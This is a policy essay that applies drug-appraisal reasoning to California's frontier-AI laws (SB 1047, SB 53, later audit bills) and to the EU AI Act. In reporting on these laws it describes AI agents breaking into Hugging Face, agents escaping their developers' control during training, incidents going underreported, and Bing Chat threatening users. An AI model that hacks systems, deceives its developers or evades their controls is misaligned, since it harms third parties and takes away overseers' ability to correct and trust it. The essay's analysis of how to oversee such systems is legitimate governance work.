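Anthropic writes its own safety cases and decides how much risk is acceptable. A government could take over part of that decision by passing a law. But a law's benefits and costs are also uncertain, so the government has to appraise it much as a drug committee appraises a drug. It can adopt a strict rule at once, adopt a milder one and learn from it, commission research first, or do nothing. California has tried most of these since 2024.

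The International AI Safety Report, which experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write for governments, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Most people in the California debate accept some version of this but disagree about what the state should do while the evidence is limited.

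### From a veto to a disclosure law

State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have been the first AI safety law in the United States. It would have required developers of frontier models to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep a means of shutting their models down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The bill would also have banned deploying some models and created a dedicated regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026).

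Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers were hypothetical. Critics also called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source AI. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*), and this call led to a working group of experts.

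The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, drawing on existing research, history, modelling and simulations. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage the risks and disclose how they do it, and others check what they disclose.

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use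 of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased parameters, but the law sets no standard for any of these. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The California Legislature's text of the bill requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer,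 according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and employees who report dangers are protected from retaliation.

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's annual audits and shutdown requirement. In September 2026 California partly restored the audits. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations for legislation that would go beyond SB 1047 in some respects. The state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and have the power to order a dangerous model shut down. It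 could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations include compulsory testing, which suggests that SB 813 by itself doesn't require developers to hire an independent assessor.

### Fitting a law to the four recommendations

The veto of SB 1047 was a rejection followed by a request for research. It was not an "only in research" recommendation, because California did not test the bill's rules in a study. The state could, for example, have audited two willing developers for a year and looked at what the auditors found and what the audits cost. The working group reviewed evidence that already existed, so nobody learned how a yearly audit or a compulsory shutdown plan would work in practice.

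SB 53 is closest to approval with research, since developers comply with the law while the state collects information from them. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) described it similarly in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, calling it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

California enacted a different measure in SB 53 from the one it rejected in SB 1047. It is as if NICE had turned down a drug and then paid for a blood test to find out how ill the patients were. The test might show that patients need the drug, but not whether it works. Similarly, SB 53's reports could show how often models escape their developers' control, but not whether outside audits would have prevented this, because the law doesn't require any audits.

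There is also no comparison group, because New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and developers sell the same models in every state and are unlikely to keep separate safety practices for each. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law. States are therefore learning mainly about requirements that large developers were already largely meeting voluntarily.

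California also left out the parts of approval with research that make it a decision method. No official seems to have published an estimate of the value of the evidence from SB 53, or named a finding that would lead the state to add audits or repeal the law. The closest thing to a scheduled review is the Department of Technology's role in advising the Legislature on updates to the law's scope. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general write detailed rules, but the Legislature replaced that power with the department's advice. The advice can keep the law aimed at the right companies, but it need not address whether disclosure is enough.

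Politicians have reason to avoid naming the result in advance, since doing so would give opponents something to dispute and might bind a later governor. Drug committees face less of this pressure.

### What SB 53 has produced

The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI had disclosed the attack voluntarily. Mission Local reported that the law also did not cover similar breaches by Anthropic's and Meta's models.

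*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth applies only when a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls, does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in doing so shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and nobody had designed the test to make them attack a real company, but it is hard to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe from an attack that caused little financial damage and no injuries. A developer has to settle these questions before it knows whether to report, although the report is supposed to help the state settle them.

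California learned more from its older legal powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and breaking the Unfair Competition Law. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, his complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. It also alleges that after an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. Arnold and Llerena said existing reporting laws would probably not reveal details such as how long a company takes to act on a warning.

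No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta says the company failed to give detailed information on dozens of the other incidents.

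The published frameworks have been of some use. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). Breaking its own framework could now violate state law, whereas before SB 53 it would mainly have embarrassed OpenAI. But the group had to work from public documents, and the claim remains an allegation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the state would have no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed the bill, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

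Outsiders can't yet see the rest of the evidence. The risk summaries go to the state in confidence, and officials don't have to publish their yearly anonymised account of incidents until 2027, according to ObjectSecurity, a software security company. Officials may already have learned a good deal from the summaries.

In November the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published a review of SB 53 titled *Trust but Verify*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step and say that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. They also consider it unsettled which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. In a drug study, researchers would have settled such matters before enrolling the first patient. Singer had praised the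 law in 2025, and some contributors to the review have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so its criticisms probably deserve more weight than its praise.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Two members of Congress who opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they had no regrets. Khanna thinks the federal government should regulate AI.

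The attack doesn't prove that the veto was a mistake, because an appraiser judges a decision by what people knew when they made it. A better criticism is that the bill's opponents in 2024 asked whether harm had been proven, when they should have asked how much harm to expect. The congressional letter stressed that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties. Claxton objected to the same reasoning in drug appraisal. A lack of proven harm doesn't show that the expected harm is small, and nobody in Sacramento published an estimate of it.

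### The option to wait

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute makes the economic argument for patience using the idea of a real option, a firm's right, but not obligation, to make an investment later. A regulator holds a similar right and uses it up by passing a law. The value of a new rule should therefore account for this lost flexibility as well as the rule's direct effects. Arrow and Fisher found the same option value in undeveloped land, where developing the land corresponds to passing the law.

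Rinehart adds that governments can act while they wait. He points to consumer protection law, powers to recall products, and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. Bonta's lawsuit partly supports him, because it relies on laws that are not specific to AI, and the investigation behind it apparently found dozens of unreported incidents. But the suit also shows the weakness of relying on such laws, since it came four months after the attack. The state is asking each defendant for $2,500 per violation, which is trivial for OpenAI, though a court order to change its testing would matter more.

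Charlie Bullock and Christoph Winter agree that heavy regulation now would be a mistake, but think the option to regulate later is worth little to a government that couldn't use it. Bullock (2026) calls their strategy "radical optionality". Under it, a government would avoid restricting developers in the short term while it hires experts, protects whistleblowers, and requires companies to report what they know. He cites the UK AI Security Institute, which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, as an example of early investment. Unlike the holder of a financial option, who can always buy the share on the agreed day, a government without staff who understand frontier models can't write a competent rule, however much evidence arrives.

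Bullock mentions the libertarian objection that it is optimistic to give an agency powers and trust it not to find unnecessary uses for them. He can't promise that officials won't abuse their powers, but he thinks developers would rather face a competent regulator than a hurried one after a public scare. The opposite objection, that dangerous models may arrive before the capacity is ready, is harder to answer. He accepts that anyone confident in the benefits of strict regulation will find his approach too weak.

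In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on deployment is a substantive rule, while a duty to document risks is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these help to supply the missing understanding.

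They also think that, without rules, the evidence that appears tends to be reassuring. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it was lost in 1986, and those successes made engineers more relaxed about warnings. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because the records might later be used in court. If they are right, a government that waits for evidence will get a biased sample, and collecting more of the same evidence won't correct the bias.

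Casper and colleagues list 15 process goals, including outside risk assessments, monitoring after release and incident reporting. They expect critics to object that the burden is excessive and that the rules will lead to stricter ones. They reply to the first objection that large developers have already promised to do much of this, and to the second that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded legislators, which is what evidence is for. The second reply is fair, but it doesn't address how legislators might misread a long list of minor incidents.

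Casper and colleagues mainly criticised *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which held that highly committal policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They pointed out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. But both groups favoured incident reporting and monitoring, and one of Bommasani and colleagues' goals was a blueprint that would match policy responses to different conditions. Casper and colleagues rightly thought the goals, as written, were too vague to use. A precise version would, for example, make audits compulsory if developers reported more than a certain number of escapes in a year. California's laws don't specify any result that would trigger such a change.

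Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". If so, that supports reporting rules, and his remaining disagreement with Casper and colleagues is mostly about whether existing law detects enough. Over the past year in California, existing law has done rather better at detection than SB 53.

### Which is harder to undo

The option argument assumes that passing a law is the irreversible step, but deployment can be irreversible too. An example with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on the comparison between the two.

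Suppose a strict rule like SB 1047 gains 10 units a year if frontier AI turns out to be as dangerous as the rule's supporters fear, and loses 5 units a year in delayed products and wasted effort if it doesn't. Suppose also that the chance of danger is 0.3 and that the rule would matter for ten years. On average the rule would lose 0.5 units a year, so a committee that could never revisit its decision would reject it on present evidence.

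Now suppose that evidence settles the question after two years, whatever the state does. If the state waits and adopts the rule only if it proves necessary, it gains 8 × 0.3 × 10 = 24. If it adopts the rule now and repeals it if it proves unnecessary, it loses 1 in the first two years and then gains the same 24, for a total of 23. The table also shows the results when half the cost of an unnecessary rule survives its repeal, and when waiting permanently loses half of the later benefit of a necessary one.

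| What cannot be undone | Strict rule now | Wait two years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 24 |
| Half the cost of an unnecessary rule | 9 | 24 |
| Half the benefit of a necessary rule | 23 | 12 |
| Both | 9 | 12 |

When both the rule and the deployment are easy to reverse, it hardly matters whether the state regulates now or gathers evidence first. Rinehart describes the case in the second row. Wiener's supporters describe the one in the third, where developers publish open weights or businesses come to depend on unsafe products before the state acts.

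The choice also depends on how long the evidence takes to arrive. Suppose each year of waiting permanently loses a tenth of the rule's later benefit, and a tenth of the cost of an unnecessary rule remains after repeal. Waiting is then slightly better if the evidence takes one year (24.3 against 23.4), but acting now is better if it takes three (17.1 against 14.7).

A disclosure law can make evidence arrive sooner. Suppose evidence would take five years without the law and two years with it, and nothing is irreversible. The law then raises the value of waiting from 15 to 24 units, so it is worth passing if its total cost is below 9 units. That is nearly as much as the strict rule would cost over those two years if it proved unnecessary. This result supports Casper and colleagues' view that thin evidence is a reason to pass process rules, but the argument fails if the law does not speed up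 the evidence. SB 53 did not capture the most informative incidents of 2026, so most of its value so far depends on what the confidential summaries contain.

Arnold and Llerena's remedy fits value-of-information reasoning closely. They would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risk, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that have hurt nobody. They would also require regular reports on unreleased models. If companies had to report only when they carried out a risk assessment, they would have a reason to skip the assessment. More reports would take more work to write and read, and officials might miss the important ones, so they suggest letting companies combine minor incidents into periodic summaries.

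The example also suggests treating releases differently depending on whether the model can be withdrawn, since waiting loses more when it can't. This would have been politically difficult in 2024, because one of the main objections to SB 1047 was that it would harm open-source AI. A shutdown rule would have been hard for open-source developers to meet, and a rule applied before publication would have been more useful. Neither rule would have directly addressed the Hugging Face attack, which came from models that OpenAI was testing internally.

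### A law that is harder to revise

California added to SB 53 within a year of passing it. The European Union's AI Act is harder to change because amendments need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Strict duties in a law that is hard to change belong in the second row of the table, and a cautious legislator would want stronger evidence before writing them.

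The EU did revise the act in 2026, postponing its duties on high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to choose between job applicants. The delay shows that even a cumbersome legislature can relax a duty before it takes effect, though it is not evidence about how to regulate frontier models, which come under separate provisions. Relaxing a duty later would be harder, because companies would already have spent money on compliance that they could not recover. Companies that prepared early for the original deadline had already spent some of that money, and may be slower to prepare for the next one.

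Postponing the high-risk duties also delayed some of the evidence the EU would need to judge whether those duties are sensible, because they include keeping logs and monitoring systems after sale. The EU would have followed Casper and colleagues' distinction more closely if it had delayed only the restrictions and left the record-keeping in place.

The act does collect more evidence than American law. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues found that the EU met nine of their 15 goals in full and five in part, while the United States met one in full, by having a government AI institute. Arnold and Llerena expect the European AI Office to receive information useful to American officials, and the act allows the EU to share it with other countries under a confidentiality agreement. California could therefore learn from a law it could not have passed, much as health systems use each other's trial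 results.

Legislators can also make a strict rule easier to undo by including a sunset clause, which ends the law on a fixed date unless they renew it. The clause would move a law like SB 1047 from the second row of the table towards the first, and would also supply the review date that SB 53 lacks. But companies might delay complying in the hope that the law would lapse, and legislators might let a useful rule expire because renewing it was too much trouble.
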